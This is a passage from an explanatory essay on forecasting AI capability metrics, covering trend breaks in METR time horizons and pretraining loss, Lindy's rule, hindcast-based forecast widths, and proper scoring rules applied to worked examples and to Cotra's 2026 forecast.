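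The study has limits as a basis for a simulation. The two-line model described the break well once it had begun, but this is no evidence that anyone could have forecast it, because no one could fit a line to reasoning models before any existed. On each single metric, several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well as the two-line model, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine the growth rate precisely. The three metrics that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers easily and reinforcement learning works well, so a forecaster should expect a smaller break on tasks that are harder to check.

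Estimates of the break's size vary with the method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates a 90% acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index from April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon from October 2024. If a break of this kind came halfway through the year in the worked example, a 40% steeper slope would add 0.6 doublings and a slope three times as steep would add 3. With average growth kept at 3 doublings, the answer would be 15% in the first case and 26% in the second. Nguyen and Fithian also found that some parts of the time-horizon scale are much easier to cross than others, so past jumps may be poor guides to future jumps of the same number of doublings.

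The number of breaks is also unclear. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), looks at each company's best scores separately and finds one break at each. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If there had been two industry-wide breaks, the industry's trend should now be about four times as steep as it was originally, and it isn't. On this reading, Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI, and METR may have mistaken the resulting speedup for an effect of AI assistance. A forecaster who accepts this should count one new method that spread slowly, while one who thinks AI assistance caused the second break should count two and expect the speedup from AI assistance to continue.

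Even the form of the Anthropic break is open to dispute. METR described it as a slope 1.9 times as steep. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the same scores and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fit them quite well. The smaller slope change would lead to much slower growth over several years, but the two versions are hard to tell apart with data from so few AI models.

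A forecaster can learn only a little about the size of the next break from one known break, and Pesaran and colleagues' approach can be used to calculate how little. Suppose the forecaster measures each break by the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the slope, so that a doubling is 1 and a halving is −1. The forecaster starts with no view on whether breaks speed up or slow down progress on average, so the initial estimate of the average is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Single breaks are assumed to vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1. After one break that doubled the slope, the best estimate of the average is 0.5, and the forecast for the next break has a standard deviation of 1.22. The median forecast is that the next break multiplies the slope by 1.4, with about a two-thirds chance of a factor between 0.6 and 3.3. The chance of a slowdown is 34%,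 close to the 15 in 40 that the worked example assumes.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Breaks can also appear in measures of the inputs to capability. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For every token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then average the negative natural logarithms:

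loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports this measure for the company's models on text from OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

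*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected lines to 13 of the models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before a bend in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. The ratio is less certain than the existence of the bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

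The ratio is so high partly because the earlier line was nearly flat. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which is nearly three years older. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change OpenAI made with GPT-4o in 2024 to how it divides text into tokens. The newer, longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early line look flatter than it was, but it would not explain a fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole graph is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI itself says the test data are limited.

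If the fall is real, it could be a one-time gain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. Such a delayed gain should count as a jump in level, after which the loss should return to a slower decline. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is certain. Pachocki expects more to come, and writes that a similar burst of basic advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. Ten months of data after the bend are not enough to choose between these views.

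A break in the loss trend is only indirect evidence for a forecast of time horizons or benchmark scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, mostly because of reinforcement learning. The 2024 break therefore raised capability without lowering loss. In 2026 the reverse seems to have happened. According to Techkoll, METR found no break in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in METR's own index to match the one in loss. METR researchers suggest that AI models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, and that improvements in this can raise scores even when loss barely changes.

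Techkoll relays METR's view that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The forecaster could reasonably use the evidence on loss to raise the chance of an upward break in the coming year, but adding a break to the simulation as though capability had already jumped would go too far.

The same data led Pachocki to propose a limit that would create a downward break in the trend: developers would agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor AI systems better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but objects that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so developers could still use it to improve capability under a limit on loss alone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support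 the idea but add that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force. If companies later relaxed the limit, capability could grow very fast for a time and return close to the original trend.

A simulation should treat such a limit as a slowdown followed by a possible rebound. If a limit halved growth for six months in the worked example, the metric would be 0.75 doublings behind when the limit ended, and might then recover most of the loss. A permanent break of −1.5 would describe this poorly, especially for a question that resolves a year or more after the limit ends.

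### Evidence from other technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in nearly forty technological trends. Katja Grace, who led the work, summarized it in 2020. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. They found ten well-supported jumps of more than a hundred years, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic. They also found dozens of jumps that were smaller or less certain.

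If each trend covered a hundred years, ten jumps in about 4,000 years of trends would be one every 400 years, or roughly 0.25% a year. The true rate for a randomly chosen technology is probably lower, because the researchers picked some trends after people had suggested they contained jumps.

This figure cannot replace the 25% in the worked example, because it refers to far larger breaks. On a trend of 3 doublings a year, an upward break of 1.5 doublings is half a year of progress. Even ten years of progress would be 30 doublings, enough to take a time horizon from 27 hours to over three million years. When a metric grows this quickly, a break can greatly change a one-year forecast without being unusual by AI Impacts' standard. The historical cases are better evidence about whether enormous jumps are possible than about how often ordinary ones occur.

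The Median Group, another research group, built an interactive model in which AI advances through insights, meaning fundamental discoveries that raise capability without requiring more resources. In the model, human-level AI arrives once researchers have accumulated enough insights. The main inputs are the pace of discovery and the number of insights still missing. If insights arrive at random, averaging two a year, and 20 are missing, the average wait is 10 years, with a standard deviation of 2.2 years. But nobody knows how many are missing. If 10 and 40 are equally likely, the average wait could be either 5 years or 20, a much larger difference than random timing produces.

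A count of insights gives a rate for the simulation but not the size of each insight, and most insights are too small to break a trend. If twelve insights a year each added a quarter of a doubling, they would produce the worked example's 3 doublings a year with a standard deviation of only 0.87, close to the trend model's original 0.75. A forecaster who entered every published insight as a separate break worth 1.5 doublings would get absurdly fast growth. The simulation's rate should count only large discoveries, which people usually can't identify until afterwards.

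### Lindy's rule

When a forecaster has no good theory of what keeps a trend going, its age offers a rough estimate of how long it will last. Under Lindy's rule, which Scott Alexander recommends for this purpose in his Astral Codex Ten post, something that has lasted T years has this chance of lasting at least t more:

T / (T + t)

The formula follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend lasts L years in total, the fraction T/L is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t more years if L is at least T + t, or equivalently if T/L is at most T/(T + t). The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published essentially the same reasoning in 1993.

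Alexander dates the era of scaling up AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it lasts another two years is 7/9, or 78%, so it has a 22% chance of ending within two years and an even chance of ending within seven. Alexander calls seven years the average remaining time, but it is the median. The average is infinite under this formula, because the chance of the era lasting much longer falls so slowly.

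The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander says that the median time until a trend changes shape should equal the time since its last change. METR's trend steepened in late 2024, about two years ago, so starting there gives a 50% chance of another change within two years. Both estimates can be reasonable, because the 22% refers to the end of a long period of rapid progress and the 50% to the next change in its speed. A break in the simulation is a change in speed, so only the 50% matches it.

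The rule also assumes that a forecast is made at a random moment in a trend's history, which is doubtful because people tend to study a trend when it has just become impressive or has just begun to change. Alexander questions the formula too, asking what its distribution of lifetimes could mean for AI. He thinks forecasters should first look at how fast data centers and algorithms are improving. The rule also ignores known limits. It makes a trend seem safer every year it survives, but a trend that depends on budgets growing fourfold a year gets harder to sustain with age. Finally, the rule doesn't predict the direction or size of a break.

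Counting past breaks makes better use of the record. Suppose breaks arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and the forecaster has seen k of them in T years. With a standard prior that assumes very little about the rate (the Jeffreys prior), the chance of none in the next t years is

(T / (T + t))^(k + ½)

Lindy's rule is the same formula with an exponent of 1, so its estimate falls between those for zero and one past breaks. With a seven-year record, the chance of a break in the next two years is 12% if the record contains no breaks (k = 0), 31% if it contains one and 47% if it contains two.

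The next table applies the one-year version to the worked example, keeping average growth at 3 and the balance between upward and downward breaks at 25 to 15.

| Breaks counted in seven years | Chance of a break in the next year | Chance of at least 4 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 11% |
| 1 | 18% | 14% |
| 2 | 28% | 17% |
| 3 | 37% | 20% |

The 40% total chance of a break in the original example is therefore high for a metric with one clear break since 2019. A forecaster who counts only the arrival of reasoning models would give 14% instead of 21%. Someone who also counts a separate break from AI assistance would give 17%, and could go higher if they think breaks are more frequent now than in 2019.

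## Setting the width of a forecast from past errors

To simulate breaks, forecasters need a rate and a size for each kind of break, and they have little evidence for either. Instead of guessing, they can measure how far similar forecasts missed in the past and use those misses as the spread of the new forecast. Large misses count in full whether they came from a breakthrough, a shortage or a badly chosen curve, so forecasters don't have to identify the cause.

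The errors used to set a forecast's width should come from hindcasts, in which a forecaster fits a model to data up to a past date and compares its forecasts with what followed. The scatter of the data around a fitted curve is a poor substitute because fitting minimizes that scatter.

### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran thousands of hindcasts on the costs of different technologies. They began with yearly data for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyethylene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They treated the logarithm of each cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

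y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks accumulate, like the jumps in the random-arrival model. Each hindcast took four steps:

1. Choose a past year and take the m most recent yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond mostly used m = 5.
2. Estimate μ from the average of those changes and K from their standard deviation.
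3. Forecast the value τ years later by adding τ × μ to the latest value.
4. Subtract the forecast from the true value and divide the error by the estimate of K.

The last step puts fast and slow technologies on one scale, which allowed the researchers to pool 6,391 errors from forecasts of up to 20 years. If the random walk is right, the variance of an error before that division is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

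The first term comes from τ future shocks, each with variance K². The second comes from the estimate of μ. An average of m changes has variance K²/m, and a forecast τ years ahead multiplies the mistake in μ by τ, and so its variance by τ². With a five-year window, the formula gives these values:

| | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from future shocks | 1 × K² | 3 × K² |
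| Variance from the estimated slope | 0.2 × K² | 1.8 × K² |
| Total variance | 1.2 × K² | 4.8 × K² |
| Standard deviation | 1.10 × K | 2.19 × K |

The three-year forecast is therefore twice as uncertain as the one-year forecast. If the forecaster knew the slope exactly, it would be only 1.73 times as uncertain.

The same arithmetic works for a metric that rises. Suppose a capability metric gained 2, 3, 2, 4 and 4 doublings in the last five years. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, so the forecast is 3 doublings after one year and 9 after three. Five changes give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation K, so Farmer and Lafond use Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than a normal distribution. With four degrees of freedom (m − 1), its 90% range extends 2.13 standard deviations each way, compared with 1.64 for a normal distribution. The one-year interval runs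 from 0.7 to 5.3 doublings and the three-year interval from 4.3 to 13.7, or 20-fold to 13,000-fold growth.

The chance of at least 4 doublings in the next year is 21%. It was 9% under the trend model in the worked example, which had the same average and a standard deviation of 0.75. The two years with 4 doublings may each have contained a breakthrough, but the calculation does not require knowing whether they did.

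### Shocks that continue into the next year

The real errors grew with τ roughly as the formula predicts, but their squares were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond explain the difference by autocorrelation, a tendency for one year's surprise to continue into the next:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θ × v(t − 1)

Here v(t) is the new shock in year t. They found that θ = 0.63 matched the errors best, so a shock of one doubling would bring another 0.63 doublings the next year. A new training method could have this effect if some companies adopted it a year after others.

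For a five-year window, their approximate formula leaves the one-year variance almost unchanged, at 1.16 × K², but raises the three-year variance from 4.8 × K² to 7.4 × K². The formula still understates the forecast error for such a short window, because correlated shocks also make the estimate of K too low. Their simulations include this effect and match the doubled squared errors. Doubling the squared error makes an interval 1.4 times as wide, so the three-year interval in the example would run from 2.4 to 15.6 doublings.

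The value of θ is uncertain. Estimates from individual technologies average only about 0.25, and the higher figure may partly reflect other failures of the model, such as trend breaks. Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks separately, though their data contain several clear ones. This matters little for setting the width of a forecast, because the forecaster needs to know the size of the errors more than their cause.

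Their sample may still make forecasts look too reliable. They dropped 13 technologies because costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster working partway through those years could not have known which technologies to drop.

Faster progress also seems to be less regular, since K rose with the rate of improvement across the 53 technologies. If that relationship held for a metric growing by 3 doublings a year, K would be 1.2 or 2.3 doublings, depending on which of the paper's two fitted curves the forecaster used. Both figures are well above the 0.75 in the worked example, but they are extrapolations, because the fastest technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, improved by only about 1.2 doublings a year.

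### Stated ranges that were too narrow

Forecasters who choose a range by judgment usually make it too narrow. In experiments from before 1982, people gave 98% ranges for quantities that researchers could check, and 20% to 45% of the true values fell outside the ranges.

Scientists make the same mistake about their own measurements. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2012, reprinted from 1986), Henrion and Fischhoff compared older values of quantities such as the speed of light with later, more precise ones. They counted how often the new value was more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one. This should happen about 2% of the time if the error bars are accurate and errors are normally distributed, but new values often fell outside the old error bars. After many apparent discoveries could not be confirmed, particle physicists adopted a threshold of five standard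 deviations for claiming a discovery.

*An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) used such records to correct for unsuspected errors. In three sets of measurements from nuclear and particle physics, 15% to 30% of later values were more than two standard deviations from the earlier ones, compared with the 5% that a normal distribution predicts. About 5% were more than four standard deviations away, roughly 700 times the predicted share.

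His explanation is that scientists underestimate the standard deviation by a factor that varies from case to case. He supposed that the true standard deviation is s times the stated one, where s is at least 1 and s − 1 follows the positive half of a normal distribution with standard deviation u. If u is zero, the stated range is right. For u of at least 1, the chance of a miss larger than x stated standard deviations, where x is at least 3, is approximately

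e^(−x / (0.7u + 0.6))

This falls much more slowly than the tail of a normal distribution. Student's t distribution has fat tails for a similar reason, since it too averages over normal distributions of different widths.

To use the correction, a forecaster collects old forecasts with stated ranges, divides each error by the forecast's stated standard deviation, and finds the u that best fits the results. Shlyakhter found a u of about 1 for physical measurements, which widens a 95% range from 1.96 to 3.8 standard deviations each way. For projections of national populations and US energy use, u was about 3, which widens the range to about 8 standard deviations each way. The energy projections made closer to the target year had smaller errors, but their stated ranges were also narrower, so the ranges were just as overconfident.

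The table applies both values to the trend model in the worked example, and adds the spread calculated from five yearly changes.

| Source of the spread | Chance of at least 4 doublings | Chance of at least 6 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Trend model, normal distribution | 9% | 0.003% |
| Shlyakhter's correction, u = 1 | 21% | 2% |
| Shlyakhter's correction, u = 3 | 31% | 11% |
| Five yearly changes, Student's t | 21% | 2.6% |

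The correction changes the extreme forecast most. It also widens the lower tail as much as the upper, so a u of 3 gives an 11% chance that the metric will end the year no higher than it began. That is too high for AI, and a record such as the longest time horizon so far cannot fall. Shlyakhter notes that separate curves for positive and negative errors fit his data better.

AI forecasts resemble the energy projections more than laboratory measurements, but that resemblance doesn't establish that u should be 3. He assumed that forecasters meant their low and high estimates to contain the truth 68% of the time, and a higher percentage would have made them look even more overconfident. He also excluded misses of ten or more standard deviations, which cut the population sample from 164 countries to 114. Both choices tend to make u too low. But applying a u of 3 to a spread taken from hindcasts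 would count past surprises twice.

People are overconfident about AI in particular, according to Carlini (2025), a computer scientist who asked his readers for 90% intervals on 30 questions about 2027 and 2030. One question was what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. He could show that the intervals were too narrow before anyone knew the answer, because no possible result fell within more than half of them. At most half the respondents could be right, although anyone could have answered "0% to 100%" and been certain to include the result.

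Carlini found similar overconfidence throughout the survey, which is stronger evidence than one example because well-calibrated people can all miss the same question. His respondents were volunteers with nothing at stake, and professional forecasters may do better. But a forecaster who widens a trend model's interval until it feels wide enough is relying on the same kind of judgment.

### Measurement error and forecast error

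A forecast can miss because progress surprised the forecaster or because the measurements were wrong. For time horizons, measurement error affects the level of the trend much more than the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. If the recorded human times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between people, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages times, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

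One possible error, not yet tested, could change the slope of the trend. If the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and horizons would appear to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

The level is uncertain for other reasons too. According to Nguyen and Fithian, experts estimated the human time for 29% of the tasks. METR (2026) estimates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Excluding the publicly available tasks cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7. Better results can also lower an AI model's horizon. Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every task shorter than 15 minutes lowers its horizon to 9 hours, because removing the failures on easy tasks makes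 the curve fitted to its results steeper.

A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or 4.3 months at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found. A forecast of when AI will really manage month-long tasks should therefore allow for an error of about four months either way from this source alone. A 10% error in the doubling time would shift the date when the trend reaches 167 hours by only about one month, because that target is just 2.6 doublings away. The two errors would be equal for a target 12 doublings away.

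If the question instead resolves on METR's published figure, an error shared by past and future measurements mostly cancels, provided METR keeps its method and tasks the same. The random noise in the new measurement remains, and it can be as large as the uncertainty about progress. Cotra's reported 95% interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.93 doublings, while the 60% range in her January forecast for the end of 2026 corresponds to 0.84. When she made that forecast, the measurement of the best AI model's horizon was less noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.54 doublings.

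Measurement noise can also make a long forecast too wide, because it does not accumulate over time as shocks do. Suppose true progress has yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, and each reading has a measurement error of the same size. The change between two yearly readings then has a variance of 0.75, with 0.25 from the shock and 0.25 from each reading. Multiplying by 3 gives a variance of 2.25 for a three-year forecast. But three years of shocks contribute only 0.75, and the first and last readings contribute 0.5, so the correct variance is 1.25 before allowing for error in the slope. A forecaster should therefore estimate shocks and measurement noise separately.

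### Short histories and larger surprises

Hindcasts need a long record, which AI metrics lack. With a five-year window, a series of T yearly values allows (T − 5) × (T − 6)/2 hindcasts. METR's time horizons cover 2019 to 2026, which gives eight yearly values and three hindcasts. Two of these are one year ahead and the third is two years ahead, so nobody can yet test a three-year forecast of time horizons this way.

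Using monthly data, or adding one observation at a time as Epoch AI did in its expanding-window tests, gives more forecast errors to work with, but the errors overlap. A jump in September 2024 affects every one-year forecast made during the previous twelve months, so twelve monthly forecasts would all miss for the same reason and provide little more evidence than one. Farmer and Lafond, whose errors also overlapped, simulated many artificial copies of their data, ran the same hindcasts on each, and checked whether the real errors were unusual by comparison. Their method keeps overlapping errors from being counted as independent evidence, but it can't make up for the missing years of data.

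Pooling errors from many technologies gives a large sample. Pooling AI benchmarks helps less, because the same AI models take all the tests and a new training method can raise many scores at once. If the errors on 30 benchmarks have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they give about as good an estimate of the spread as four independent benchmarks would. Errors from older technologies are more independent, but a forecaster who uses them has to assume that AI progress is no more erratic than the cost of chemicals or solar panels, once each is adjusted for its own K.

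The measured spread of past errors does not cover a breakthrough larger than any in the record. If past errors and the next one are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that the next will be the largest so far is 1/(n + 1) after n errors. That is 25% after three errors and about 2% after fifty. The record gives no direct evidence of how much larger the next error might be. For example, a century of errors in forecasting the power of explosives would not have included one close in size to the error caused by the first atomic bomb.

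The forecaster can fit a curve to the errors and extend its tail beyond the largest error, as Shlyakhter did, or add a separate branch for a breakthrough of unprecedented size. Suppose such a breakthrough has a 5% chance of happening next year, and would bring a 70% chance of at least 4 doublings and a 50% chance of at least 6. Combining this branch with the spread from five yearly changes raises the probability of at least 4 doublings from 21% to 23%, and of at least 6 from 2.6% to 5%. The assumed 5% chance of a breakthrough therefore has little effect on the forecast of at least 4 doublings, but the branch contributes about half the probability of at least 6.

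## Scoring a single forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number, so a forecaster can compare an adjusted forecast with the model output it replaced. In the worked example, the trend alone gave a 9% chance of at least 4 doublings in a year, and allowing for trend breaks raised the chance to 21%.

### Scores for yes-or-no questions

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950. If p is the stated probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then

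Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident mistake scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Some writers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so published Brier scores are not always comparable.

The logarithmic score, or log score, dates back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952:

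log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Lower is again better. Both rules are proper, which Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, define as meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is

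q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²
= (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q.

Some scoring rules look reasonable but are not proper. If the score were the absolute difference between p and o, the expected score would be q × (1 − p) + (1 − q) × p. For any q below 50%, this falls as p falls, so a forecaster who believed 21% would do best by stating 0%. Such a rule would reward people for assigning 0% to every breakthrough they thought less likely than not.

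The two proper rules give these scores for the worked example:

| | Model output, 9% | Adjusted forecast, 21% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.008 | 0.044 |
| Log score if the event happens | 2.41 | 1.56 |
| Log score if it does not | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The adjustment improves the Brier score by 0.204 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.036 if it does not. The two forecasts have the same expected score when the true chance is 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.204) = 15%, and the adjusted forecast does better on average when the true chance is higher. This break-even point is halfway between the two forecasts because the forecast closer to the true chance always has the better expected Brier score. On the log score, the break-even point is about 14%.

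Reporting the improvement as a percentage of the model's own score produces a skill score, a type of ratio that Gneiting and Raftery warn is generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. In this example, the adjustment lowers the Brier score by 25% if the event happens and makes it more than five times as high if it does not. A forecaster who believed the probability was 21% would have to state about 0.3% to get the best expected ratio. Subtracting one score from the other avoids this distortion, which also fades when the ratio compares averages over many forecasts.

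### Near-zero probabilities

The log score has no upper limit, whereas the Brier score can never exceed 1. Each tenfold cut in the probability given to an event adds 2.3 to the log score if the event happens. In the worked example, the trend alone gave about a 1-in-30,000 chance of at least 6 doublings, and the first simulation with breaks gave 0.6%. If at least 6 doublings did occur, the Brier scores would be almost the same, at 0.9999 and 0.988, but the log scores would be 10.3 and 5.1.

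The penalty is so heavy because a forecaster's total log score is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the whole series of outcomes, which is calculated by multiplying together their probabilities for each outcome. Giving 1 in 30,000 to something that happens divides the probability of the whole series by 30,000. Giving it zero makes that probability zero and the total score infinite, however good the later forecasts are. A tournament that uses the log score therefore needs a minimum probability, such as 0.1%.

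METR's time horizons show the same effect. METR chooses the curve that makes an AI model's successes and failures most probable, which amounts to minimizing a log score. A steep curve implies that failure on a very short task is nearly impossible, so a few such failures are enough to make the fitted curve shallower, as happened with Opus 4.6. Fitting by squared error, which works like the Brier score, gives those failures much less influence. METR also tested curves on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and curves with the same steepness for every AI model did best on both kinds of score.

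### How little one outcome shows

Even if 21% were exactly right, the 9% forecast would score better 79% of the time, because it scores better whenever the event does not happen. A single result is also weak evidence about which probability was right. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, the difference between two log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that the two forecasts assigned to the outcome. If the event happens, that ratio is 0.21 / 0.09, or 2.3 to 1 in favor of the adjusted forecast, and someone who began with even odds should be 70% confident in it. If the event does not happen, the ratio is 0.91 / 0.79, and confidence in the 9% forecast rises only from 50% to 54%.

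A "yes" would not show that a breakthrough had happened. In the version of the simulation that gives 21%, about 18% of the runs that reach 4 doublings do so without a trend break, because the metric grew faster than average.

With rarer events, a track record can be misleading for decades. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. It takes 50 years to arrive on average, and until then anyone who predicts almost 0% has a better record than someone who correctly predicts 2%. Suppose one forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0.1%. There is an 82% chance that the first ten years pass without a catastrophe, which would leave the second forecaster with the better record. When the catastrophe does come, it offsets the first forecaster's losses relative to the second from 94 quiet years on the Brier score,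 or 156 on the log score.

### Ranges and whole distributions

A capability metric can take many values, and a forecaster may prefer to state a range. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the interval to the outcome)

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval. For a 60% interval, α is 0.4, so each unit of distance adds 2/α = 5 to the penalty. Raising the top of the interval by one unit adds 1 for the extra width and subtracts 5 if the outcome lies well above it. The expected reduction equals the added width when the outcome has a 20% chance of landing above the interval, which is the right chance for a central 60% interval.

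The score can distinguish between forecasts that look equally good by simpler measures. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts with each of three kinds of 95% interval, and all three kinds contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The kind with the smallest average width did not score best, because it shrank to a single point when the outcome was hardest to predict.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges a whole distribution. If F(y) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than y, and x is the actual outcome, then

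CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

where 1{y ≥ x} is 1 if y is at least x and 0 otherwise. For each threshold y, the expression in the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be no higher than y?", and the integral adds up the scores for every threshold. The result is in the same units as the metric. For a forecast of a single value, it equals the distance between that value and the outcome. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has an exact solution:

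CRPS = σ × [z × (2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (x − μ)/σ

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and φ is its density. The log score also works for distributions, with the density at the outcome replacing the probability.

The next table compares two normal forecasts centered on 3 doublings. The narrow one has a standard deviation of 0.75, from the trend model, and the wide one has a standard deviation of 1.2, from adding breaks to that model.

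| Actual doublings | CRPS, narrow | CRPS, wide | Log score, narrow | Log score, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 1.37 | 4.19 | 2.49 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 2.33 | 8.63 | 4.23 |

The wide forecast scores worse than the narrow one on both the CRPS and the log score if growth matches the trend. As growth rises far above the trend, the wide forecast's advantage levels off at about 0.25 on the CRPS but keeps increasing on the log score.

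The choice of score can therefore change how much widening looks best. Gneiting and Raftery studied 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, where typical errors were 1.55 times as large as the stated spread. When they multiplied the spread by different factors, 1.62 gave the best average CRPS and 2.41 gave the best average log score. Under an improper rule that rewards a high density at the outcome, the best factor was 0.05, which would have removed nearly all the uncertainty from forecasts that were already overconfident.

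### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

In January, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by December 31. Her median was 24 hours, and her 60% range was about 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she adjusted her median upward because recent growth might have been faster. She expected that METR would be unable to accurately measure a horizon as long as 40 hours.

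By March 5, Cotra thought her forecasts for software engineering were "much too conservative", because Opus 4.6 had already reached a time horizon of about 12 hours with ten months of fast progress remaining. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if a horizon that long could be measured. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains her whole January range, so the measurement was too noisy to show whether the true horizon was in that range.

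The score also depends on which tasks count. When METR published its results for Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the old tasks. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November came from the newer tasks.

The table gives scores for Cotra's January forecast and for a forecast based on the trend alone, under four possible outcomes. The trend forecast takes "somewhat less than 20 hours" to mean 19 and uses the same relative spread as Cotra's. All scores are in doublings, and the CRPS columns treat both forecasts as normal on a logarithmic scale.

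| Outcome | Hours | Cotra, interval score | Cotra, CRPS | Trend alone, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, Opus 4.6 | 12 | 3.0 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Old tasks, top of the reliable range | 16 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| New tasks, November | 27 | 1.4 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Cotra's guess in March | 100 | 8.0 | 1.59 | 1.92 |

On the new tasks, the outcome so far is inside her range and close to her median, and her adjustment improved on the trend. A judge who accepted only reliable readings from the old tasks could not count anything above 16 hours. The trend alone scores better for any outcome below about 21 hours, so by that standard her adjustment made the forecast worse. An outcome of 12 hours would fall below her whole range.

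Her March guess missed the November figure by at least 1.9 doublings, compared with 0.17 for her January median. This does not prove that the revision was a mistake, because she was guessing about tasks like METR's old ones, and a 27-hour horizon on harder tasks may correspond to a longer horizon on the old ones.

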